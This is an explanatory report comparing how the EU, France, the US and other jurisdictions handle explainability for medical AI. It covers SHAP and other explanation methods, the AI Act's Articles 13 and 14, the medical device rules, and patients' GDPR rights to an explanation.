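# Explainability Requirements for Medical and Other Safety-Critical AI: How Jurisdictions Compare

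## What is an explanation of a medical AI system, and whom is it for?

Explainability requirements are laws and non-binding official recommendations that call for the reasons behind an AI system's output to be given in a form a particular person can understand. In medicine, they apply to software that marks suspected tumours on scans, estimates a patient's risk of an illness or suggests a treatment. Regulators in the European Union, the United States and elsewhere all want some form of explanation from the companies that make such software, but they use different terms for it, and some require it while others only recommend it. Regulators of aircraft, cars and nuclear plants face much the same question of what explanations to ask for.

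The question of explanation arises because of how developers build medical AI systems. Programmers used to write medical software rule by rule. With machine learning, developers instead fit a model to past cases, and a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the known answers well enough. The most accurate models now in healthcare use deep learning, which means neural networks with many layers of such numbers (Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable AI in Healthcare*). Calling these models black boxes is slightly misleading because, as *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) points out, one can describe the workings of even the most complex model completely. But that description is too long and tangled for anyone to make sense of, so any explanation that a person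 can use has to leave out most of the calculation.

### Transparency, interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

Explainability has no universal definition, according to Blackman and Veerapen's review of 34 publications on whether clinical AI needs to be explainable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency offer one official definition in their joint principles, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. They define transparency as the degree to which appropriate information about a device reaches the people who need it. That information includes the device's "logic", meaning how it arrived at a result, and explainability is the degree to which a person can understand that logic. This makes explainability one part of transparency. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine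 relationship* (Giorgetti, Contissa and Basile, 2025) instead treats the two as separate and argues that a system can have either one without the other.

Distinguishing transparency from explainability makes laws easier to compare. Transparency here means disclosing facts about a system, such as its purpose, training data, error rates and limits, while explainability concerns the reasons for its output. A company could publish every test result for its scan-reading software without knowing why the software marked a particular scan. Another could supply a coloured picture to explain each result but never disclose that it had tested the software only on adults. The first company might satisfy a law that requires transparency, so the legislators' choice of term matters a great deal.

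Developers can provide the reasons for an output in two ways. They can build an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can follow how it turns inputs into an output. Or they can build whatever model works best and then produce a post-hoc explanation, an account that a separate method generates after the model has run. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), describes interpretable models as their own explanations. Its examples include decision trees and regression, which adds up weighted inputs. Post-hoc methods often need no access to the model's internals, because they run the model on chosen inputs and record the outputs.

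Some researchers think that choosing an interpretable model reduces accuracy. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disagrees, and Phillips and colleagues report her view that interpretable models are just as accurate in many cases. The effect on accuracy probably depends on the task. Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar note in *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare* that black-box models have become the default for images, and that even a formally interpretable model can give reasons too complex to follow. A decision tree with several thousand branches is one example.

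A post-hoc explanation, unlike an interpretable model, can be wrong about how the model works. Faithfulness usually means how closely an explanation matches what drove the output. Phillips and colleagues call it explanation accuracy and separate it from decision accuracy, which is whether the output was correct. A model can reach the right diagnosis while its explanation misdescribes how. A faithful explanation might do the most good when the diagnosis is wrong, since a doctor could see the bad reason and overrule the result. Researchers test separately whether the common explanation methods are faithful.

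Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers the whole model ("across all patients, lactate matters most"), while a local one covers a single output ("for this patient, it was the breathing rate"). *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) observes that most methods for complex models are local. Giorgetti and colleagues, however, judge current explanations better suited to checking how a model works overall, for instance whether it relies on medically relevant data, than to explaining one patient's result.

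### What an explanation looks like

The simplest kind of explanation is a scoring rule short enough to read. For example, a hospital ward's rule might give two points for high blood lactate, one for low blood pressure and one for age over 75, and trigger a call to a doctor at three points. A nurse can work out the score by hand and object to it. The rule explains both the whole model and each individual result. It doesn't explain why lactate gets two points and age only one, which depends on the choices of the people who designed the rule and the data they used.

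When a model is too complex to read, the most common substitute is feature attribution, which gives each input (a "feature") a number for how much it contributed to the output. One popular method, LIME, runs the model on many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, fits a simple model to the results and reports the simple model's weights. Another, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory to divide the output among the inputs.

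For scans, the typical explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the result. Radiologists can take it in at a glance, but a bright patch over the left lung shows only where the important pixels were. The patch could reflect the shape of a nodule, its density, or a scar beside it, and the radiologist has to guess which. Giorgetti and colleagues report a worry that people guess according to what they already believed.

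A counterfactual states what would have changed the result, for example that the system would not have raised the alarm if this patient's lactate had been normal. Producing one requires only running the model again with altered inputs, so a company can provide counterfactuals without revealing the model's design. But Imrie and colleagues warn that several different changes might each have changed the result, and that an input left unaltered in one counterfactual may still have been able to change it.

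An explanation can also be a written rationale. A large language model, which generates text from patterns it has learned in other text, can produce a diagnosis followed by a paragraph of reasons in ordinary medical prose. FDA's glossary of digital health terms lists free-text explanations as one form of explainability, alongside heat maps and SHAP. This form is the easiest to read and the easiest to over-trust. The model generates the reasons the same way it generates the diagnosis, so a persuasive rationale may not describe how the model reached that diagnosis.

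### How the Shapley formula shares out a prediction

SHAP deserves a closer look, because it is so widely used and because its numbers seem more definite than they are. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced it as a way to give each feature an importance value for one particular prediction. It rests on the Shapley value, which game theorists use to split a team's winnings fairly among its members. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the formula for the credit due to feature *i*:

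$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Here *D* is the full set of features, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's output when only the features in *S* are present. The bracket on the right is the change in output when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction weights that change by the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. The credit given to *i* is therefore the average change it makes when features are added one at a time, taken over all possible orderings.

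Take a model that estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It puts the risk at 10% for a patient with neither of two warning signs, 30% with high lactate alone, 20% with low blood pressure alone and 60% with both. A patient has both. With two features there are only two orders, and each gets a weight of one half:

- High lactate adds 20 points if it comes first (10 to 30) and 40 if it comes second (20 to 60). The average is 30.
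- Low blood pressure adds 10 points if it comes first (10 to 20) and 30 if it comes second (30 to 60). The average is 20.

The credits of 30 and 20 add up to the 50-point rise from 10% to 60%, and the formula guarantees that they always will.

But these credits hide how the two signs interact. Separately, the signs add 20 and 10 points, so 20 of the 50 points come from having both together, and the formula splits those 20 equally between them. Now suppose a second model gives 40% for high lactate alone and 30% for low blood pressure alone, with the other two figures unchanged. In that model, having both signs adds nothing beyond their separate effects, yet the credits are still 30 and 20. A doctor who saw only the credits couldn't tell the two models apart, even though their predictions differ by 10 points for every patient with just one of the signs.

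The credits also depend on how the software represents an absent feature. Most models can't run with a value missing, so the software fills in a stand-in. In the example, the stand-in was a patient with neither sign. If the stand-in is instead a patient with low blood pressure and normal lactate, lactate gets 40 points and blood pressure gets none. Chen and colleagues describe a starker case, in which a simple model uses height, weight and gender, and zero is the stand-in for each. For the same man and the same prediction, gender gets no credit if the developer codes men as 0 and minus 10 if the developer codes men as 1.

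Part of SHAP's appeal is Lundberg and Lee's proof that only one way of sharing the credit among features has certain desirable properties. But the proof applies only once somebody has chosen how to switch features off, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that different choices yield different Shapley values for the same prediction. The number of feature groups also doubles with every added feature and passes a million at 20 features, so most software estimates the values instead of computing them in full. Chen and colleagues counted 24 distinct algorithms for estimating them. A rule that only required companies to "use SHAP" would therefore leave open how to switch features off and which algorithm to use.

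The credits also don't identify causes in the patient. As Chen and colleagues stress, the calculation changes the values that go into the model, not the things those values measure. Thirty points for lactate means that the model's output moves when somebody alters the lactate entry. It doesn't mean that lactate is making the patient ill, or that a drug to lower it would reduce the danger, since high lactate may be a consequence of the infection. Nor can the credits show whether 60% is a good estimate of this patient's risk, because they would be the same either way.

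### Four audiences

McDermid and colleagues classify the possible recipients of an explanation by why they want one and when. Their list includes insurers and courts. Four of these recipients matter most in medicine. The questions here draw on their scheme and on the one by Imrie and colleagues.

| Audience | When | Typical question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | Before sale | Which inputs drive this model, and do they make medical sense? | An account of the whole model, with its test results and limits |
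| Clinician | While deciding on care | Why this result for this patient, and should I act on it? | An account of the single output, with its uncertainty |
| Patient | When the result affects their care | What does this mean for me, and can I challenge it? | A plain account of the result and of the part it played in the decision |
| Investigator | After harm | What went wrong here, and could it happen again? | Accounts of both the output and the model, plus records of the event |

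An example from McDermid and colleagues shows what an assessor might gain from an explanation. They trained two neural networks on records from 1,839 intensive-care admissions to predict whether a patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the hour. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 86.5% and 87.1%. Feature attribution suggested that the slightly more accurate network gave noticeable weight to age and gender, while the other gave them almost none and relied more on things a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. An assessor with only the accuracy figures would have had no reason to ask about this difference. McDermid and colleagues do not call the second network less biased, since removing a characteristic from a model rarely removes the bias.

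Clinicians have less time and more information, because the patient is in front of them. What they want varies by specialty. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a doctor performing an endoscopy may need to see where the lesion is and which features suggest a different diagnosis, whereas a pathologist may need evidence that they can trace in the tissue. Few clinicians seem to want the mathematics. In *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, which concerns devices that adjust their own stimulation of the nervous system, clinicians cared less about full disclosure of the algorithm than about outputs that made sense in context. McDermid and colleagues think counterfactuals could be useful when the doctor has information that the model lacks, such as a biopsy result that contradicts its output.

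The algorithm matters even less to patients. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that they need explanations about health outcomes and what the result implies for treatment. They may also ask what they could change to get a better result, and Imrie and colleagues suggest using counterfactuals to answer this. However, if a model treats frequent hospital visits as a sign of danger, a counterfactual could correctly show that fewer visits would have lowered a patient's score, even though staying away from hospital might well harm the patient.

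An investigator has to reconstruct one event and then judge whether the same fault could affect other cases. This is feasible if the hospital kept the inputs and the model is "locked", which in FDA's glossary means that the same input always produces the same output. A model that keeps learning during use may behave differently by the time anyone investigates, unless someone saved the version used in the event.

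One explanation will rarely suit all four audiences. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that the more fully an explanation describes a model, the fewer people can follow it. Researchers have mostly favoured technical specialists like themselves. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a systematic review of systems that analyse patients' speech, found that every included study aimed its explanations at this group. McDermid and colleagues argue that explanation methods describe what a model did but don't justify it, and that people must give the reasons why it was acceptable to build and use the model that way.

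### How a device reaches the market, and which rules bind

Broadly, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. The stated purpose largely determines the device's risk level under the law. Makers can mostly check the lowest-risk devices themselves, but someone else must examine the evidence for riskier ones before sale. In the United States, the FDA does this, and makers usually have to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In the European Union, a notified body, which is a private organisation with official authority to assess products, examines the evidence and issues a certificate. The maker can then apply the CE mark to declare that the product meets EU law. After sale, the maker must keep monitoring the device and report serious incidents.

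The rules along this path differ in legal force. Statutes and formal regulations are binding, and a company that breaks them risks a fine or losing its right to sell. But EU laws also open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that help courts interpret the binding articles but create no duties themselves. Giorgetti and colleagues make this point about the EU's data protection law, which mentions a right to an explanation in a recital.

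Official guidance sets out how a regulator interprets the law and what it expects to see. A company may comply with the law in another way, but it should expect more questions. Technical standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization and cover methods in more detail than statutes usually do. The EU's general law on AI, for example, mentions neither heat maps nor SHAP, as Barbosa and colleagues note. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, but companies can have a strong incentive to do so. If the EU has formally listed a standard under one of its laws, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

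Some official documents carry less weight than guidance. FDA and its partners offer their transparency principles only as "considerations" for good practice, and FDA's glossary, which defines explainability, includes a notice that it is neither agency guidance nor an enforceable requirement.

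## Does EU law require medical AI to explain its outputs?

From 2 August 2028, EU law will require most medical AI systems to be transparent enough for clinicians to interpret their outputs and use them properly. It will not require a system to give reasons for every output, and it will not prescribe a method of explanation. The requirement comes from the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which will apply alongside the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and its counterpart for laboratory tests, the IVDR. But a pending revision of the device rules could exempt medical devices from most of the AI Act before the requirement takes effect.

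### How a device becomes a high-risk AI system

The AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk AI systems", and Article 6(1) sets two conditions for this category. The system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, which include the MDR and the IVDR. That law must also require an outside body, which for medical devices is a notified body, to assess the product before sale.

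A device's risk class under the MDR therefore largely determines whether it counts as high-risk under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) summarises the four classes, from I (low risk) through IIa and IIb to III (high risk). Under the MDR's Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It moves up to IIb if a bad decision could seriously harm someone's health or make surgery necessary, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Manufacturers need a notified body for classes IIa, IIb and III, so software that predicts sepsis or reads scans will count as high-risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects the vast majority of AI devices to do so. The label is a bit misleading, since the MDR itself treats class IIa devices as only low to medium risk.

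Some medical software falls outside Article 6(1) of the AI Act. Makers of most class I software can declare compliance themselves, so the article would not cover an app that calculates fertile days for someone trying to conceive. Annex III separately lists some uses as high-risk whatever the device class, including emergency patient triage. Software that a hospital builds for its own patients also seems to fall outside Article 6(1), because Article 5(5) of the MDR lets hospitals use it without a notified body's certificate. This gap may grow, because the pending revision would allow hospitals to transfer such devices to other institutions when this serves public health, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*.

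Legislators also narrowed the high-risk category in 2026. Under the political deal that Taylor Wessing describes, an AI feature that only assists users, automates a routine step or makes a service more efficient no longer counts as high-risk merely because it is part of a regulated device. It still counts as high-risk if its failure would endanger health or safety.

### What Articles 13 and 14 require

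Article 13(1), as currently worded on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The deployer, as defined in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, is the body that uses the system, which here is usually a hospital. The provider is the body that develops the system and puts it on the market.

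The AI Act doesn't define "interpret". Suppose a program puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 60%. On a narrow reading, the Act requires only transparency, and a doctor can interpret the score if they know what it means: what period it covers, how many patients with this score developed sepsis in the company's tests, and which kinds of patients the tests left out. The company can print all of this once, in the instructions. On a broad reading, the Act also requires explainability, so the doctor needs to know why the score is 60% for this patient, for example because of high lactate.

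The rest of Article 13 favours the narrow reading. Article 13(3) lists what the instructions for use must contain. The system's purpose, tested accuracy and known risks are compulsory for every system, whereas the items on explaining and interpreting outputs apply only "where applicable". Explaining and interpreting are also separate items, which suggests that the legislators saw them as different. The item on explanation only requires the provider to describe the system's ability to supply information that helps explain its output, so a provider whose system has no such ability would have nothing to describe.

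"Where applicable" probably means "wherever the company chose to build an explanation feature", not "wherever users need an explanation". The phrase appears in a list of contents for a manual, which would be an odd place to put a duty to redesign the product. The drafting history also supports this reading. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version of Article 13 that would have required providers to use all the technical means available, given the state of the art, to make outputs interpretable. The final law leaves this requirement out.

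Article 14, on human oversight, gives the broad reading more support. Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". Those people must also be able to override the output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a suggestion because a machine made it. A doctor who can't see why the score is 60% has only their own examination of the patient to help them decide whether to override it. Recital 72, though not binding, also supports the broad reading because it describes systems whose deployers can understand how they work.

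Still, every one of these provisions leaves room for judgement:

| Provision | Who receives it | What the provider must supply | Qualifying words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13(1) | Hospital | A system transparent enough for the hospital to interpret and properly use its output | "sufficiently"; "appropriate type and degree" |
| Article 13(3)(b)(iv) | Hospital | A description of the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output | "where applicable" |
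| Article 13(3)(b)(vii) | Hospital | Information that helps the hospital interpret the output | "where applicable" |
| Article 13(3)(d) | Hospital | A description of the oversight measures, including technical aids to interpretation | Covers the aids "put in place" |
| Article 14(4)(c) | People overseeing the system | A system whose output they can interpret correctly | "as appropriate and proportionate" |
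| Annex IV | Notified body and authorities | Technical documentation, including the system's general logic | Smaller companies may use a simplified form |

The AI Act's requirements therefore probably depend on how clinicians will use the device. A radiologist can see at once whether software has outlined an organ correctly on a scan, and may need only accuracy figures in addition. But if software recommends withholding a treatment, a notified body could reasonably argue that doctors can't oversee it properly without some explanation of the recommendation. Even then, the company could choose to switch to a short scoring rule, add feature attributions or offer counterfactuals, or it might instead persuade the notified body that better instructions and training are enough.

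EU law does not expressly require a company that adds explanations to show that they are faithful to the model. Article 13(2) requires the instructions to be correct, but an on-screen heat map is not part of the instructions. A notified body could perhaps object under Article 14(4) that a misleading heat map stops doctors from interpreting the output correctly. Neither article sets a threshold for faithfulness or a way to measure it, so these questions will largely be left to technical standards and the notified bodies' own practice.

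The rules on technical documentation come closest to requiring an account of the model itself. Under Annex IV, the provider must record the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, and how relevant its different parameters are. The provider must also assess which technical measures deployers need to interpret the outputs. But the file is for notified bodies and authorities, and Annex IV gives doctors no right to see it. A provider could also describe the general logic of a neural network (its structure, training data and training goal) without being able to explain any of its outputs.

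Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act give patients no direct rights, so whether patients can demand an explanation depends on Article 86 and on data protection law.

### What the device rules already require

Until August 2028, medical devices have to meet only the MDR or IVDR on these points. Annex I of the MDR, which sets out the safety and performance requirements for all devices, does not require them to explain their outputs. Software must perform reliably and repeatably. The transparency requirements apply to its instructions, which must cover the intended purpose, the intended patients and users, the device's performance and any remaining risks, in terms that the intended users readily understand.

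A duty to explain could still arise indirectly. Annex I requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors as far as possible, taking into account the users' knowledge and training. If tests showed that doctors often misread a sepsis score, the manufacturer would have to reduce those errors, and showing the main reasons for the score might be one way to do so. Manufacturers must try to make the design safer before they rely on a warning in the manual. But an explanation could also create a risk that the manufacturer had to control, for example if doctors who saw a heat map trusted wrong results more often.

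The IVDR goes slightly further for laboratory tests. A test's instructions must cover how to calculate and interpret the result, including the mathematical approach behind the calculation. This gives the laboratory a full explanation of a test that combines three protein levels in a formula, but it is much less clear how to usefully describe a neural network that classifies tissue samples.

In June 2025, the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which national device regulators work together, published MDCG 2025-6, guidance on how the device rules and the AI Act fit together (MDCG, 2025). The Artificial Intelligence Board, the equivalent group of national representatives for the AI Act, endorsed it. According to the legal scholars Sofia Palmieri and Henrik Nolte in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Simplification or Back to Square One?*, the guidance's main point is that the AI Act complements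 the MDR and IVDR by addressing risks specific to AI. The MDR and IVDR address the risks of medical software but don't explicitly cover those risks.

This implies that Articles 13 and 14 would add to the device rules, though how much they would add on explanation is less certain. The two sets of rules overlap heavily on a device's accuracy figures and known limits. The clearest addition is Article 14(4), because the MDR has no equivalent list of what the person overseeing the software must be able to do. MDCG 2025-6 is guidance, so it can't oblige anyone to use a particular explanation method.

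### The French duty of explainability

France already has a law that expressly requires explainability. Article L. 4001-3 of its Public Health Code, which parliament added through the bioethics law of August 2021, covers medical devices whose algorithms learned from large amounts of data. It requires the designers to make sure that the algorithm's operation is explainable to users. This duty is more direct than anything in the AI Act, because it is not qualified by "where applicable" or "sufficiently" and it applies even if no one has shown that users misread the output.

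The article requires designers to make the algorithm's operation (*fonctionnement*) explainable, so a good general account of how the model works might be enough, without reasons for each output. The article doesn't define explainability or set a penalty of its own. It leaves the health minister to specify the types of device and how professionals should use them, after consulting the French health technology and data protection authorities.

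The article also requires a health professional who decides to use such a device to make sure that the patient knows about it and, where relevant, is told the resulting interpretation. Professionals must be told that the algorithm is in use and must have access to the patient data it used and the results it produced. None of these duties requires anyone to tell the patient why the algorithm gave its result.

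France might also struggle to enforce the duty against a product that meets EU requirements. Article 24 of the MDR stops member states from restricting the sale of compliant devices, except where the regulation allows it. If a French authority tried to ban a CE-marked sepsis program only because its designers couldn't explain how it works, the manufacturer would have a strong argument that EU law forbids the ban. The French duty may therefore matter more in hospitals' purchasing decisions, or in a lawsuit after a patient is harmed.

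### When the AI Act will apply to devices

The 2028 date comes from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which amended the AI Act and was published on 24 July 2026. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for employment or education, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). For medical devices, this is a year later than the original date. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on whether technical standards and other compliance tools were ready, but Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, insisted on fixed dates.

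Some devices will have much longer to comply. According to Cuatrecasas, a company that lawfully puts at least one unit of a model on the market before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. In 2030, a hospital might choose between two sepsis programs, only one of which has to comply with Articles 13 and 14. Companies update software often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend on which updates count as significant. The rule also gives companies a reason to launch before August 2028.

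The same legislation nearly removed medical devices from the AI Act's main regime. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by the laws listed in Section A of Annex I, but not to those covered by the laws in Section B. On 26 March 2026, as Medical Device Network reported, Parliament voted by a large majority to move the MDR and IVDR from Section A to Section B. The Council wanted to keep them in Section A, and the deal of 7 May kept them there.

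As a compromise, the deal gave the Commission a power to limit the AI Act's requirements for devices where the device rules already offer equivalent protection. Taylor Wessing notes that manufacturers must follow both sets of rules until the Commission uses this power. The power could affect explainability requirements even if devices stay in Section A. For instance, the Commission might decide that the MDR's rules on instructions already cover what Article 13(3) requires. That would be harder to argue for Article 14(4), because MDCG 2025-6 acknowledges gaps in the MDR.

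### The dispute over the device revision

The move to Section B is again under consideration in a separate bill, COM(2025) 1023, which the Commission proposed in December 2025 to simplify the MDR and IVDR. Under the bill, devices would formally remain within the AI Act, but Articles 13 and 14 would no longer apply to them directly. The Commission argues in recital 23 of the text circulated by the Council of the EU that applying both sets of rules in parallel could create overlapping requirements and stifle innovation.

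The Commission could then write AI requirements into the device rules. It would have to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account, though not necessarily copy them. But recital 23 says only that the Commission "may" do this "where needed". For machinery, which the 2026 regulation did move to Section B, the Commission must adopt the replacement rules by 2 August 2028. Palmieri and Nolte pointed out that the Commission had proposed no such rules for devices when they wrote. If it never adopts any, a scan-reading program will need a notified body's approval but won't have to meet any version of Article 14(4).

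The bill would also change Rule 11, which could take some software out of the high-risk category whatever happens to Section B. Software now in class IIa could drop to class I, where manufacturers don't need a notified body, and it would then no longer meet the second condition in Article 6(1). Lawyers disagree about how often this would happen. In *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), Baker McKenzie expects the change to allow more software into class I, but warns that the new criteria leave too much room for interpretation because they depend on whether a situation is "serious" or "critical". Gleiss Lutz worries that the wording is so broad that software could fall into class IIa even when used in non-serious situations, which would leave hardly any software in class I.

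Support for the move has grown among governments since the May deal. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, records that several delegations backed the Commission's plan for a single framework for AI devices, and that some wanted to add to the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements for the sector. On 3 December 2026, Parliament's public health committee voted on its version of the bill, which largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 8 December. As of June, the full Parliament was aiming to vote in early 2027, and the two institutions must then agree on a final text.

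MedTech Europe, which represents device manufacturers, has campaigned for this outcome. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), it argues that the MDR and IVDR already impose rigorous requirements suited to medical technology. It says that adding the AI Act makes compliance more complex without making devices safer, and may delay patients' access to new products. It wants the high-risk requirements to apply through the device rules, with one assessment instead of two.

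The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, opposes the move. In September, its *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* warned that devices could drop out of the AI Act's scope as a side effect of a reform meant for another purpose. After the committee's vote, the association said that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients, which suggests that the committee kept at least part of the exemption. Its *Medizinprodukte* similarly criticised the Council's position for lowering safety requirements for AI. The association proposes lighter and cheaper assessments for manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety, instead of lower requirements for everyone.

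Both organisations have a financial interest, since MedTech Europe's members pay for compliance and several TÜV companies are notified bodies that earn fees for assessing devices. Palmieri and Nolte have no obvious commercial interest, and their objection bears more directly on explanation. They argue that clinicians would be left with MDR-style instructions, which typically cover a device's purpose and performance but contain little about the uncertainty of its outputs, automation bias or how a model's accuracy can decline over time. Hospitals would still expect doctors to interpret the outputs and deal with unusual cases. Palmieri and Nolte add that companies that have already invested in explainability could lose out to competitors that do the minimum, and that later Commission rules could force sudden, expensive redesigns.

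MedTech Europe's argument about duplication is stronger than its argument about safety. Companies and their users gain little from having accuracy figures described under two laws. But regulators acknowledged in MDCG 2025-6 that the device rules don't explicitly cover AI-specific risks, which makes it hard to argue that the AI Act adds nothing. Palmieri and Nolte, on the other hand, may overstate what clinicians would lose, since Articles 13 and 14 are heavily qualified and the MDR's duty to reduce use errors would remain. Neither side can cite measured effects on patients, because the requirements haven't yet applied to any device. The Commission also didn't carry out an impact assessment for the bill, reasoning that the key features of the device rules would stay the same.

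The most important issue for explainability is probably whether the final law obliges the Commission to write replacement requirements, and by when. A binding deadline, like the one for machinery, could preserve most of Articles 13 and 14 inside the device rules. If the Commission may write the requirements but doesn't have to, medical AI might be left with no specific requirement that its users can interpret its outputs. If Parliament and the Council don't finish the revision by 2 August 2028, Articles 13 and 14 will apply to new devices from that day, so companies can't safely stop preparing for them.

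## What explanation can a patient demand?

A patient in the EU can usually obtain the data a medical AI system used about them and the result it gave, but can seldom demand the reasons for that result. EU data protection law grants a right to an explanation only for automated decisions, and a hospital can usually point out that a doctor made the decision. The AI Act adds a right that applies even when a doctor is involved, but it excludes most medical devices.

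The idea of a right to explanation predates deep learning. *The Right to Explanation in AI* (Noë, Bouhouita-Guermech and Zawati, 2025) traces it to France's 1978 data protection law, which let people learn and challenge the logic behind automated processing.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them as significantly. Under Article 15(1)(h), people subject to such a decision can ask the controller for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use their data, which in medical care is usually the hospital. Recital 71 also mentions a right to an explanation, but it is not binding, and Giorgetti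 and colleagues consider the right closer to a recommendation.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), has since made the binding articles much stronger in two cases about credit scores. The first, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually called *SCHUFA*, after the German credit agency involved. A lender turned down a woman after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and argued that its clients made the decisions.

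The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. On SCHUFA's view, the agency would have had no duty to explain the refusal, and the bank generally wouldn't have had the information to do so.

A medical score could meet the same test. Suppose a hospital's doctors start treatment for sepsis whenever the software puts the risk above 50%, and almost never otherwise. The score then largely determines treatment, even though a doctor signs off. Applying SCHUFA here is an extrapolation, since the Court ruled only on credit agencies and a hospital often runs the software itself. But the hospital, like the bank, may struggle to explain the score, because the company that built the model has the details.

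Proving that doctors rely on the score this heavily would be hard, because doctors who examine every patient and agree with the software 95% of the time leave much the same records as doctors who simply click "accept". Evidence of what doctors did when the score conflicted with their own findings would be better, but a patient is unlikely to have it.

If the doctor does weigh the score against an examination and other tests, Article 22 probably doesn't apply, and the patient has no right to meaningful information about the logic. The right matters most when no clinician looks at the case, such as when an app refuses someone an appointment or an insurer's software rejects a claim.

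Hospitals also have a strong legal reason to keep doctors in charge. The CJEU described Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, with exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. For health data, Article 22(4) also requires explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A hospital avoids these restrictions if a doctor really decides. Having a doctor decide is probably good for patients in other ways, but it removes their right to the reasons for the score, even if the doctor doesn't know those reasons either.

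### What counts as meaningful information

The second ruling, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), set out what people can demand once Article 22 applies. A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally. This did little to explain the refusal, and the Austrian court thought the information suggested she was creditworthy. A court-appointed expert concluded that, to check the assessment, she needed the formula, the values it assigned to her, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

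The CJEU found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15(1)(h), covering both how the mechanism works and its result. The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because people can't readily understand them. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the controller from this duty.

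The Court suggested that a counterfactual, which describes how different data would have changed the result, might be enough. The hospital could tell the sepsis patient that the score would have been 20% instead of 60% if their lactate had been normal. The right to an explanation therefore seems workable even for deep learning.

This weakens one objection to explanation rights. Noë and colleagues studied Quebec, the first Canadian province to create a right to an explanation of any automated decision in healthcare. They argue that such a right will either be a gesture to calm public fears or burden doctors so heavily that it holds medicine back, with no middle ground. They reason partly that nobody can fully understand systems modelled on the human brain. But a patient doesn't need to understand the whole network to learn that the lactate reading made the difference, and a short counterfactual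 looks like a fair middle ground. Their complaint that Quebec's wording is vague is stronger, since when they wrote, no court there had tested what an explanation must contain.

The words "actually applied" may matter a great deal for medical AI because they come closer to a legal duty of faithfulness than anything in Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act. The CJEU noted that if the woman's real credit profile differed from the one the agency had described, the agency had to explain how it reached the real one. A patient could make a similar argument if a hospital supplied a SHAP chart that misdescribed its model. However, the Court didn't discuss post-hoc methods, and few patients could show that a chart was wrong.

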